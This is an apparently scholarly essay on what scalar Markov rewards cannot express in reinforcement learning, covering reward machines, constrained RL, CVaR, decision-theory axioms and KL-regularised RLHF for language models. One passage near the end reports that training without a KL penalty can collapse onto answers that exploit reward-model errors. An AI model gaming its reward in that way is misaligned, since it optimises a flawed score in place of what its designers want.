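Putting the whole history in the state is rarely practical. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) notes that no algorithm can guarantee efficient learning if rewards and transitions can depend arbitrarily on the past. An agent may never see the same history twice.

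Often the state needs only a small summary of the history. If Alice cares about the highest payoff in a run, that summary is the highest payoff so far, m. She can set the reward for each new payoff x to max(x, m) − m, and without discounting these rewards add up to the final maximum. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for this objective kept no such record and in effect maximised the highest expected payoff. Later work fixed this mistake by adding variables to the state.

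A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe an agent that must find equipment, then mine gold or platinum, then take it to a market, while avoiding traps:

| Progress so far | Event | New progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finds equipment | Equipped | 0 |
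| Equipped | Finds gold | Has gold | 0 |
| Equipped | Finds platinum | Has platinum | 0 |
| Has gold | Reaches market | Finished | 1 |
| Has platinum | Reaches market | Finished | 1.1 |
| Any | Enters a trap | Finished | 0 |

The reward for reaching the market depends on the past, but it is Markov if the state includes both the agent's square and its progress. With five stages of progress, a map with 100 squares has 500 states. A learner that knows the machine can avoid some of the extra work, because after each move it can calculate what the same move would have earned at every other stage.

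Bourel and colleagues measure the benefit of using this structure by regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning. For an environment with O states and A actions, and a machine with Q states and at most E relevant events in each, one of their bounds grows with √(Q²E + O²A). The bound for a standard method, which treats every pair of environment and machine states as an unrelated state, grows with QO√A. With O = 100, A = 4, Q = 5 and E = 3, the two expressions are about 200 and 1,000. These figures leave out constants and factors common to both bounds.

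An ordinary reward machine always gives the same reward for the same event at the same stage, so it can't model market prices that vary. Corazza and colleagues let the machine output probability distributions over rewards instead. They prove that two machines with the same average outputs lead to the same optimal policy, so random rewards don't add to the goals that expected return can express.

Finite memory also limits how high a machine can count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves north some distance and must then move south the same distance. A machine with one state per distance works only up to a fixed maximum. The paper's machines store the distance in a variable, which removes the maximum but can make the number of underlying states infinite. The agent can also see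 the machine's current state. In an earlier system that hid it, the same action in the same place could earn different rewards for reasons the agent couldn't see, and agents learned history-dependent tasks less effectively.

### Remaining budgets

Suppose Bob makes the safe-or-risky choice three times (5 for certain, or 11 or 0 at even odds), and Alice forbids any final total below 10. If he fixes his three actions in advance, he can gamble only once, for a mean of 15.5. If the state includes his total so far, he can gamble first, then gamble twice more after a win or play safe twice after a loss. His final total is then always at least 10, and its mean is 16.

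Alice can enforce this with a penalty for ending below 10. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent overspends its budget. In a finite problem, a large enough finite penalty also works.

A limit on a probability is harder to encode. Suppose Alice allows a total below 20 in at most 40% of runs. With the total in the state, a reward of 1 for reaching 20 makes the lowest-risk policy optimal, with a risk of 37.5% and a mean of 16. But Alice wants the highest mean within her limit. The policy that achieves it is the same, except that after winning the first round it gambles on both remaining rounds with probability 0.2. Its risk is exactly 40% and its mean is 16.1. Adding the total to the state turns her rule into a limit on an expected cost, but the best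 policy must still randomise, as in the one-round problem, so no fixed reward makes it the only optimum.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises rewards when the agent breaks a constraint. The method covers limits on expected costs, probabilities and CVaR. In the paper's experiments, it beat leading alternatives on expected return, constraint enforcement or both.

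The 2026 paper on average-reward problems replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one. If z is the running record of the constraint and z′ is its next value, the penalty uses Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where Φ is a function with a bounded slope. Over a run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only a penalty for the change in Φ between the first record and the last. This penalty depends on the trajectory, so it is an inner objective. In effect, the method limits the constrained quantity in each run, whereas Alice limited its average over runs. The two limits can nearly agree in one very long run, because good and bad luck even out, but they differ in a single gamble.

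### CVaR and the return so far

CVaR isn't an inner objective, but by the formula given earlier, here with b in place of z, it is the maximum of a family of them:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α }

For a fixed b, the expression in braces is an inner objective. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this objective in 2011 to solve CVaR problems, as described in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They added the return so far to the state, found the best policy for each b, and then chose the best b.

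In the earlier coin example, Bob gets a sure 20 half the time and otherwise chooses between 5 for certain and an even chance of 11 or 0. With α = 0.5 and b = 11, the final rewards are:

| Outcome | Return | Shortfall below 11 | Reward, −shortfall/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe action | 5 | 6 | −12 |
| Gamble wins | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble loses | 0 | 11 | −22 |

Before the toss, planning to gamble scores 11 − 22/4 = 5.5 and planning to play safe scores 11 − 12/2 = 5. Both scores are the true CVaRs. If Bob reaches the choice, gambling is worth −11 on average and playing safe is worth −12, so he gambles as planned.

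Any b from 11 to 20 gives the same result, but Bob plays safe when b is below 10. The best achievable score is 5 for every b from 5 to 10 and rises to 5.5 at b = 11, so a search that starts at b = 7 and makes small changes would find no improvement. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* therefore tries a grid of values. The designer still has to choose the grid's range.

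The right b also depends on the environment. If Bob always reaches the choice, gambling has a CVaR of 0 and he should play safe, but b = 11 would still make him gamble. Even in one environment, there may be no single b that reproduces the whole CVaR ordering, because that ordering can violate independence.

The same method works for a variance penalty, because the variance is the smallest value of E[(G − b)²] over all b. With a penalty of c times the variance, the score is

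E[G] − c Var(G) = max over b of E[G − c(G − b)²].

It works less well for a criterion that is a minimum of inner objectives. The same paper also considers the mean over the best fraction α of outcomes, which suits searches where only exceptional solutions matter, such as the search for faster matrix multiplication algorithms. This criterion is

min over b of { b + E[max(G − b, 0)]/α }.

Suppose one policy always returns 1 and another returns 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, each scores 1. Choosing the second with probability 2/3 and the first otherwise scores 4/3, the best possible score. The minimising b for this mixture is 2/3, and the corresponding reward also gives each original policy a value of 4/3. Optimising that reward therefore finds the right value, but a learner may return either original policy, which scores only 1.

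When the criterion uses a maximum, any policy that is optimal for the reward defined by the right b is also optimal for the criterion. But with a minimum, the best policy may be a mixture, and any fixed reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes its parts optimal, even if they are not optimal for the criterion.

### What the extra state costs

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and there is no discounting, a run of H steps has at most 10H + 1 possible totals. But if rewards are arbitrary, every history can have its own total. Lazzati and Metelli point out that with S states and A actions, there may be (SA)^(H−1) totals before the last step. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 260 trillion.

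Rounding each reward to a multiple of θ limits the number of possible reward totals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ten steps at θ = 0.01 leave about 900 totals. A policy that uses these totals can match an expert's return distribution to within a Wasserstein distance of Hθ = 0.1, where H is the number of steps and returns range from 0 to 10. Doubling H without weakening this guarantee requires halving θ, which roughly quadruples the number of totals.

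The guarantee is weaker for rare events. At α = 0.05, it allows an error of 2 in CVaR. It does little to limit errors in the probability of missing a threshold, because a return of 4.99 is very close to 5 but fails a requirement of at least 5. More data can't easily replace rounding either. Lazzati and Metelli construct problems with 11 states and 10 steps in which 999,999,999 expert runs aren't enough to match the probabilities of exact returns closely, even if the learner knows the environment.

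Discounting adds a complication because later rewards are worth less. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* tracks the return with a stock c, which becomes (c + r)/γ after a reward of r. If Bob needs a return of 11, he starts at −11. After a reward of 5 at γ = 0.9, his stock is −6.67, so he needs another 6.67 as valued at the next step. Changing the initial stock gives a trained agent a different task without retraining. An agent that learns to finish with a stock of 0 collects three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2.

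The stock doesn't record how many steps have passed, so the paper's guarantees require an objective whose ranking of returns stays the same when all returns are scaled by γ. Exponential utility doesn't meet this requirement. One remedy is to add the time to the state.

Runs without a time limit cause a different problem. Suppose an agent can either collect 1 and stop, or wait, and its objective is the probability of a return above 0. This probability is 1 however long the agent waits, as long as it eventually collects. A planner that considers one step at a time may therefore choose to wait at every step and never collect anything. The paper proves that its methods work for discounted runs without a time limit if the objective also changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the return. This objective does not meet that condition.

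### Multipliers in the state

When a fixed reward can't single out the best policy, the reward can change as the agent acts. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) does this for constraints by putting the Lagrange multipliers in the state.

In their example, a robot can move from a central room to either of two side rooms. From a side room it can stay or go back. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room, and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 is optimal, because it divides the robot's time equally among the three rooms.

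No fixed weighting selects this policy. Suppose each step earns 1 in the centre and λ in either side room. If λ is below 1, the robot spends half its time in the centre, which is too much. If λ is above 1, it never returns to the centre. If λ is 1, all policies earn the same reward. Giving the two side rooms different weights makes the robot neglect one of them.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train the robot to act well for every combination of multipliers, treating each combination as fixed. When the robot is in use, each multiplier rises if the robot has spent too little time in the corresponding room and falls if it has spent more than enough. While both multipliers are below 1, the robot alternates between the centre and the more neglected side room. When one is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays in the corresponding room until that multiplier falls. This oscillation divides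 the robot's time correctly, although it makes the last policy of Lagrangian training unreliable.

They prove that if some policy exceeds every requirement and certain other conditions hold, the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1. The average reward then differs from the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the multipliers' step size.

This guarantee applies to each long run, whereas an ordinary limit on expected costs applies only to the average across runs. For example, a robot could toss a coin once to choose one of two side rooms, then spend two thirds of its time there and a third in the centre forever. Each side room would get a third of the time on average across runs, but in every run the robot would neglect one of them.

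However, stopping the updates and keeping the latest policy doesn't work, because no single policy in the sequence is guaranteed to be close to optimal. The guarantee also applies to long-run averages, so it is of little use to someone who will use the robot for one short run.

### Rewards that follow the gradient

Zahavy and colleagues apply the same idea to maximising any concave function F of the occupancy measure, which they state as minimising a convex function. These objectives include constrained problems, imitating an expert, and exploring as evenly as possible. In the simplest version, each round's reward is the gradient of F at the average occupancy measure so far, so the reward for a transition is the rate at which F would rise if that transition became slightly more frequent.

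Suppose a robot divides its time between two rooms, and Alice wants the division to be as even as possible. She measures evenness by entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the share of time in the first room. The gradient gives each room a reward of −1 − ln(share so far). If the shares are 80% and 20%, the rewards are −0.78 and 0.61, so the next policy spends all its time in the second room. That moves the average towards 50% each, where both rewards are −0.31 and every policy is optimal.

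Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with suitable learning algorithms, the average of K rounds is within an amount proportional to 1/√K of the optimum. The individual policies may never converge, but in small problems one can average their occupancy measures to recover a single randomised policy, which here chooses each of the two rooms with equal probability.

The guarantee requires a concave objective. Some methods for discovering diverse skills use a reward of the same form, but Zahavy and colleagues note that these methods maximise a convex function, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

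*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends such methods to large environments whose transition probabilities have a simple structure in terms of known features. The gradient depends on how often the current policy makes each transition, which is hard to estimate when there are many states. If the method collects new runs for every update, the number of runs needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. Reusing old runs reduces this to 1/ε², the same rate as for ordinary rewards, though with an additional error that depends on which policies the method can represent.

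One can also combine a moving reward with a larger state. If the state contains the whole history, the occupancy measure at the last step gives the probability of every trajectory. One can then in principle optimize a concave outer objective on those probabilities, including the limit on totals below 20, but there are usually too many histories for this to be practical.

### Whether a moving reward is a Markov reward

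At any moment, a moving reward assigns a number to the latest transition, and an ordinary learner can maximise it. Zahavy and colleagues called their paper *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* because their method can use any algorithm for ordinary rewards as a component. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, call their gradient a pseudo-reward and say that objectives of this kind generally aren't the expected sum of any fixed rewards.

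If a Markov reward is defined as a fixed function R(s, a, s′), a reward that changes with the policy isn't Markov, because the same transition earns different amounts depending on what the agent did in earlier rounds. The reward also doesn't convey Alice's preference. Once the robot divides its time evenly, both rooms earn the same, so the current reward no longer distinguishes the even division from staying in one room forever. Her preference is in F, which she needs to calculate the next reward.

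If the definition of reward allowed it to depend on the policy, the reward hypothesis would be trivially true for any goal with a numerical score. Alice could take any score F(π) and give Bob a reward of (1 − γ)F(π) at every step, and his return would be exactly F(π).

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues include the multipliers in the state as a record of past behaviour, which makes the reward a fixed function of the enlarged state and the action. But their agent maximises that reward for each value of the multipliers separately, without planning for how its actions will change them. Its goal is therefore not to maximise the expected return of the enlarged process, as it would be under the reward hypothesis.

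## Whether the preferences that reward misses are reasonable

No Markov reward can express a threshold on a probability, no matter how much information the state includes. A defender of scalar reward can still argue that nobody should want such a threshold, because it violates an axiom of rational choice.

These objectives satisfy transitivity, because each ranks policies by a score or an explicit order. The dispute is about independence, continuity and completeness.

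### Allais's two choices

In 1953 Maurice Allais designed the best-known counterexample to independence, which consists of two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second, but no utilities fit both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A in the first choice means that 0.11 u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 u($5 million), and preferring B in the second means that it is smaller.

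In each row, the two options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first row and nothing in the second. In the other 11% of cases, A pays $1 million and B gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million, whichever row it is. Independence therefore requires the same preference in both rows.

One reply keeps the axiom but describes the outcomes in more detail, because ending with nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain $1 million. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has 1.2, and nothing has 0, or −2 if the agent turned down a certain $1 million. In the first choice, B then scores 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, just below A's 1. In the second, B scores 0.12 and A scores 0.11. A reward can reproduce both choices if the state records what the agent turned down.

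Johan Gustafsson warns in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that describing outcomes more finely could excuse any sequence of choices unless there is some restriction on how we do it. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A person may have good reason to mind regret, and so to distinguish getting nothing with regret from getting nothing without it. But if Alice cares only about the money Bob brings home, these outcomes are the same to her, and a finer description can't excuse her preferences.

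### A coin toss for one good

A second counterexample concerns fairness. John Harsanyi's theorem about groups assumes that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility. Diamond (1967) objected to this assumption in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, using a case like the earlier one of two users and a single reward. If giving an indivisible good to either of two people would be equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to one of them. But the toss seems fairer because it gives both a chance.

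Harsanyi replied in 1975 that independence applies to social choices as much as to private ones. He doubted that a lottery makes an allocation fairer. He also argued that even if equal chances did matter, people had already had them, because chance decided who was born into which position.

One can also redescribe Diamond's outcomes to include how the recipient was chosen. "She got it after a fair toss" and "she got it because the official picked her" may differ in value even though the same person gets the good. If tossing a coin is an action in the environment and the state records it, Alice can give Bob a reward of 1 for handing over the good after a toss and 0.8 for handing it over without one. This doesn't work if Bob randomises inside his own policy, because the state is then the same as if he had shown favouritism.

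### Exploiting an agent that breaks independence

The main argument for the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money and get nothing in return. In one of Gustafsson's examples, an academic prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the academic pays a dean $20 for each swap, first to C, then to B, then back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

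An agent that knows about all the offers in advance can avoid this trap by looking ahead. Gustafsson therefore holds that a convincing argument must show the agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision problem from the start. He gives such an argument against cyclic preferences, and his paper *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* is about independence.

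Suppose an agent makes Allais's choices and also prefers a certain million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. It enters a lottery that ends with nothing 89% of the time. Otherwise, it may choose between the certain million and the 10/11 chance. Before the draw, someone offers, for $1,000, to bind it to take the 10/11 chance. The agent reasons backwards:

1. If it reaches the choice unbound, it will take the certain million.
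2. Staying unbound therefore amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million.
3. Being bound amounts to a 10% chance of $5 million, which it prefers by more than $1,000.
4. So it pays.

It now has a 10% chance of $5 million and is $1,000 poorer whatever happens. It could have had the same chance for free if it had stayed unbound and planned to take the 10/11 chance. Bob was in the same position when he maximised CVaR and, before a coin toss, would have paid to bind himself to gamble.

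The payment is sensible, given what the agent expects to do later. Gustafsson answers the same point about cyclic preferences by saying that he is criticizing the preferences, because they prevent the agent from carrying out the plan in which it pays nothing.

### Keeping to a plan

The argument assumes that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from then on. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. Someone who rejects independence may well reject this too.

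Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan at the start and later follows it because it adopted that plan. A resolute agent does not bind itself, takes the 10/11 chance if it gets that far, and keeps its $1,000.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that risks an agent has already run still count. On his view, the agent that reaches the choice after surviving an 89% chance of nothing should compare its options as parts of the whole gamble. It then prefers the 10/11 chance and has no temptation to resist. In his best-known example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses points out that the mother prefers a toss to simply giving the other child the treat, and demands another toss. The mother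 answers that the child has already had a chance.

Under both replies, two agents with identical options may act differently because of past risks. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as an escape from exploitation. Bradley and Stefansson cite eight works from 1986 to 2014 on whether sequential choice shows that Allais's preferences are irrational, and note that similar arguments now concern the Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities.

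A designer can make an agent resolute more easily than a person can become resolute. Alice can choose Bob's whole policy at the start and never let him revise it. If her criterion always ranks a policy above the same policy with a fee attached, she won't choose the one with the fee, so Bob can't lose money in this way through any offer her model includes. But she has to decide when the plan began. If Bob takes a risk on Monday and makes a choice on Tuesday, his best action may depend on whether she counts the two days as one run or two, and the definition of CVaR doesn't specify which.

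### A limit on the chance of ruin

Suppose Alice allows at most a 1% chance of ruin and otherwise wants the highest mean return. She has three plans:

| Plan | Chance of ruin | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 99.9 |
| Standard | 1% | 100 |
| Bold | 1.01% | 1,000 |

Her rule selects the standard plan. By following it, she accepts an extra percentage point of risk of ruin for a gain of 0.1, but refuses another hundredth of a point for a gain of 900. It is hard to see how anyone could value avoiding ruin this way.

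The rule also depends on how she groups the runs. If she uses 100 robots, each with an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance that at least one is ruined is about 63%. Robots that each meet the limit would therefore exceed it if it applied to the whole group.

The limit more plausibly stands in for a trade-off that Alice hasn't stated. We can test this by asking whether she would raise the limit for a large enough gain. If she would, she is weighing ruin against gain, and an ordinary reward can include that trade-off as a fixed penalty for ruin. Alice's 20% limit on ending with 0 made Bob randomise, which a fixed penalty never requires. So if a penalty captures what she wants, Bob had to randomise only because she stated her preference as a limit.

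The limit can still be useful because Alice can choose it without knowing how bad ruin is compared with every gain Bob may come across. She would need to know that to set a penalty for ruin. With a limit, though, she may miss a gain like that of the bold plan.

### Absolute priority

Continuity rules out giving one aim absolute priority over another. Suppose Alice prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to Bob's destruction. Continuity requires that she accept some nonzero, though perhaps tiny, chance of Bob's destruction in exchange for the extra dollar. This sounds callous, but people take slight risks with their own lives for small benefits whenever they cross a road to reach a cheaper shop.

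The case for continuity is weaker than the case for independence. Gustafsson considers the exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but for continuity he finds only "almost a money-pump argument". The theory also works without continuity. Bowling and colleagues point out that Melvin Hausner generalised von Neumann and Morgenstern's result in 1953 by dropping the axiom. In Hausner's version, utilities are lists of numbers, and a later number matters only if the earlier ones tie.

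The practical objection is that exact ties are rare. Alice ranked careful work first because it tied with idling at no rescues and collected 3 cans. If careful work needed one rescue in a million days, her rule would put idling first, and the robot would never leave its dock. With a penalty of 1,000 per rescue, careful work would still score 2.999. A designer who finds the idle robot absurd wants a very large penalty for rescues rather than an absolute priority on avoiding them.

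### Values that Alice cannot rank

Completeness fails if Alice neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues ask how one could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. They quote the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

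The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder example, the choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Suppose Alice can't rank these options, and still can't when the first becomes three more people learning to read. If she had been indifferent between the original options, the third person would have made her prefer the first. Any single reward must either rank the original options or make them tie, so it can't represent her view.

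Whether this counts against reward depends on what a preference is. If a preference is whatever someone chooses, completeness holds automatically, because they have to choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preferences as judgements, and many think rationality doesn't require a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists add the weaker condition that the gaps can be filled without breaking the other requirements.

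A defender of reward can use this condition to argue that, because Bob has to do something, Alice can give him any reward consistent with the judgements she does make. But that reward will contain an exchange rate between literacy and long life that she never endorsed, and Bob will apply it as firmly as the rest of the reward. She could avoid this by keeping a set of rewards, with one extra long life worth anything from half a reader to five readers across the set, and counting one option as better only if it is better under every one of them.

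Gaps in an agent's preferences may also expose it to exploitation. An agent that has three more readers may swap them for two longer lives, since it ranks neither above the other. It may then swap those for two more readers, which leaves it worse off than when it started. It can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has given up. As with resolute choice, its decisions then depend on its past.

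### Preferences and instructions

Subramani and colleagues wonder whether formalisms more expressive than inner objectives add much, because with finitely many trajectories, any ranking that inner objectives can't express violates continuity or independence. Their argument assumes that preferences should satisfy those axioms and that Alice's ranking of policies follows from her preferences over distributions of trajectories.

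The argument supports inner objectives, which can depend on the whole trajectory, but doesn't show that a Markov reward is enough. Alice's wish for one fish meal and one meat meal violates neither axiom, yet no Markov reward on the original states can express it. Their set-up also doesn't cover incomplete preferences, because every formalism they compare produces a complete ranking.

A ranking of Bob's policies can also violate independence even when Alice's own preferences satisfy every axiom. Bowling and colleagues separate the designer from the agent, but still apply the axioms to the designer's preferences over what she observes. Alice may base her instructions to Bob on something other than her own preferences. She may have to show an inspector that he stays within a legal limit, or she may be accountable to people who never agreed to let her decide how much benefit justifies a given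 harm.

Suppose a regulator inspects Bob's policy in the safe-or-risky problem and fines Alice 1 if the policy has more than a 20% chance of ending with 0. Alice only wants to maximise her expected money. If Bob gambles with probability p, she expects 5 + 0.5p when p is at most 0.4, and 4 + 0.5p when p is higher. She does best when p = 0.4, which gives her 5.2. No function of Bob's trajectories gives this ranking, because the fine depends on the probabilities in his policy and not on what happens in any run.

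The usual defence of independence, that once a coin has landed the side that didn't come up makes no difference, fails here because the regulator responds to what Bob might have done. So does an observer trying to learn a secret bit. Always publishing the bit gives the secret away, and so does always publishing its opposite, but tossing a hidden coin to choose between them doesn't. Alice therefore has good reason to rank the mixture above both of its parts, although independence forbids it.

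## Whether these limits matter for language models

Many of the earlier examples apply less strongly to language models, even though developers often train these models by giving each finished answer a single scalar score. The state already contains everything written so far, and the objective usually includes a penalty that an ordinary expected return lacks.

### Text generation as a decision process

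A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) treats this as an MDP. The starting state is the prompt, each action is a token, and each transition adds the chosen token to the text. The model's probabilities for the next token are its policy.

Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so this MDP is a tree. Every inner objective on answers of bounded length therefore already has a Markov reward, given at the last token.

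Suppose Bob is now a language model, and Alice wants consistent spelling, either "colour" with "grey" or "color" with "gray". This has the same structure as her wish for one fish meal and one meat meal, but here the state includes the first choice, so Alice can reward a second choice that matches it.

Modal requirements also become easier, because plain text generation has one environment, and the designer knows exactly how it works.

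### The penalty for leaving a reference model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Training also penalises it for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) describes as usually the model at the start of this stage. For a given prompt, the aim is to

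maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is the answer and r(y) its score. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually comes at the end of the answer, while each token has its own share of the penalty. These shares add up to the log ratio for the whole answer. Without discounting, a penalty at every step is therefore equivalent to one on whole trajectories, as Young, Wells and Brown (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*.

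*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy by moving the score inside the logarithm:

E[r] − β E[log(π/π_ref)] = −β E[log(π / (π_ref e^(r/β)))]

Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Solving for the reward gives

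r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it can't affect the choice between them. Therefore, any policy that gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference policy is the unique optimum of the reward r = β log(π/π_ref).

Suppose Bob can refuse a request or help with it. The reference model does each half the time, and Alice wants refusals to fall to 20%. With β = 0.1, the rewards are

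refusing: 0.1 ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.092

helping: 0.1 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.047.

A gap of 0.139 is enough to make a 20% refusal rate the only optimum. An ordinary Markov reward cannot do this, because it always makes some deterministic policy optimal.

The penalty also prevents Bob from ruling anything out completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy. This may not matter much in practice, because at β = 0.1, lowering a harmful answer's reward by about 0.92 cuts its probability from 1% to one in a million.

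However, the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it isn't a Markov reward. It belongs to regularised reinforcement learning, which Subramani and colleagues found can produce rankings that Markov rewards can't. In their definition, the extra term depends only on the action probabilities, whereas the reference model's probabilities also vary from state to state. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* removes this difference:

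−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log π_ref(a)

Here H is entropy, which doesn't depend on the reference. The other term is the average of a fixed number for each action, so the designer can add it to the reward. The objective is then a Markov reward plus an entropy bonus. The uniqueness result therefore supports combining reward with this bonus, but doesn't show that reward alone is enough.

### Errors in the reward

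Even if a suitable reward exists, the reward model may not learn it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that training without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

The penalty limits this, but small errors can still do harm. In Alice's example, a reward model that overstates the gap by 0.1 reduces refusals to 8%, and one that understates it by 0.1 raises them to 40%. A larger β would make training less sensitive to these errors, but also to the accurate parts of the reward.

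Outside language models, people who write rewards by hand have similar trouble. Shi and Knox (2026) report in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even experts usually work by trial and error, and that the resulting rewards can be exploitable, count the same thing twice or conflict with people's preferences. They propose a better way to choose a scalar reward. The designer picks measurable outcomes, such as a trip's duration and cost, and then compares pairs of invented trips. Each comparison rules out the weights on the outcomes that contradict it. The number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, apart from a logarithmic factor.

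These are good reasons to work on making rewards more accurate before making them more expressive. But Alice can't show that she cares about a rate by comparing two trips or two answers. She would have to compare two policies, or at least two batches of answers.

### What the uniqueness result leaves out

To calculate the reward β log(π/π_ref), Alice must already know the target policy. The reward of +1 for doing what a chosen policy would do has the same problem. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and she would need a target probability for each.

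The reward needed to get the refusal rate Alice wants also depends on the reference model. If the reference refuses 70% of the time instead of 50%, the same two rewards produce 37% refusals. The rewards encode a correction to one particular model, so Alice's 20% target cannot be inferred from them alone.

Choosing the optimum fixes the rest of the ranking too. The objective equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*), so it ranks policies only by their divergence from the target. Suppose Alice really wants refusals to be *at most* 20%, and accepts any rate below that. Under the rewards above, the policies score as follows:

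| Refusal rate | Within Alice's limit? | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | −0.022 |
| 20% | Yes | 0 |
| 40% | No | −0.010 |
| 50% | No | −0.022 |

A policy that refuses 40% of the time earns more reward than one that never refuses, although only the second meets the limit. The policy that maximizes the reward is acceptable, but the reward doesn't express the requirement. This matters if training stops before it reaches the optimum.

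### Variety and repeated attempts

Many prompts have several good answers, and a user who asks for ten ideas doesn't want the same idea ten times. But when several answers earn the same reward, a model that always gives one of them has the same expected reward as a model that varies among them.

Training can still push the policy towards one correct answer. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number for each answer and gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, a standard gradient step raises the first answer's number twice as much as the second's, so the gap between their probabilities widens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the expected-return objective itself, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this loss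 and needs careful tuning.

The penalty preserves the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers. If the reference gives one correct answer nine times as often as another, so does the optimum. The optimum also magnifies small differences in reward. Drago and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into scores. In this model, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is a sigmoid function of the difference in utility. If 80% of raters prefer the second of two answers, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reference gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the optimum favors the second by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. A reward gap one tenth as large would preserve the 80–20 split, but the usual procedure isn't designed to find it.

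*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes another reward that changes with the policy, dividing each answer's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that answer. The average of the divided reward is the same for every policy that gives every answer a nonzero probability, because the probabilities cancel. The method's effect must therefore come from updates that treat the divisor as fixed. These updates settle where probabilities are proportional to rewards, so two answers with rewards of 3 and 1 get probabilities of 75% and 25%.

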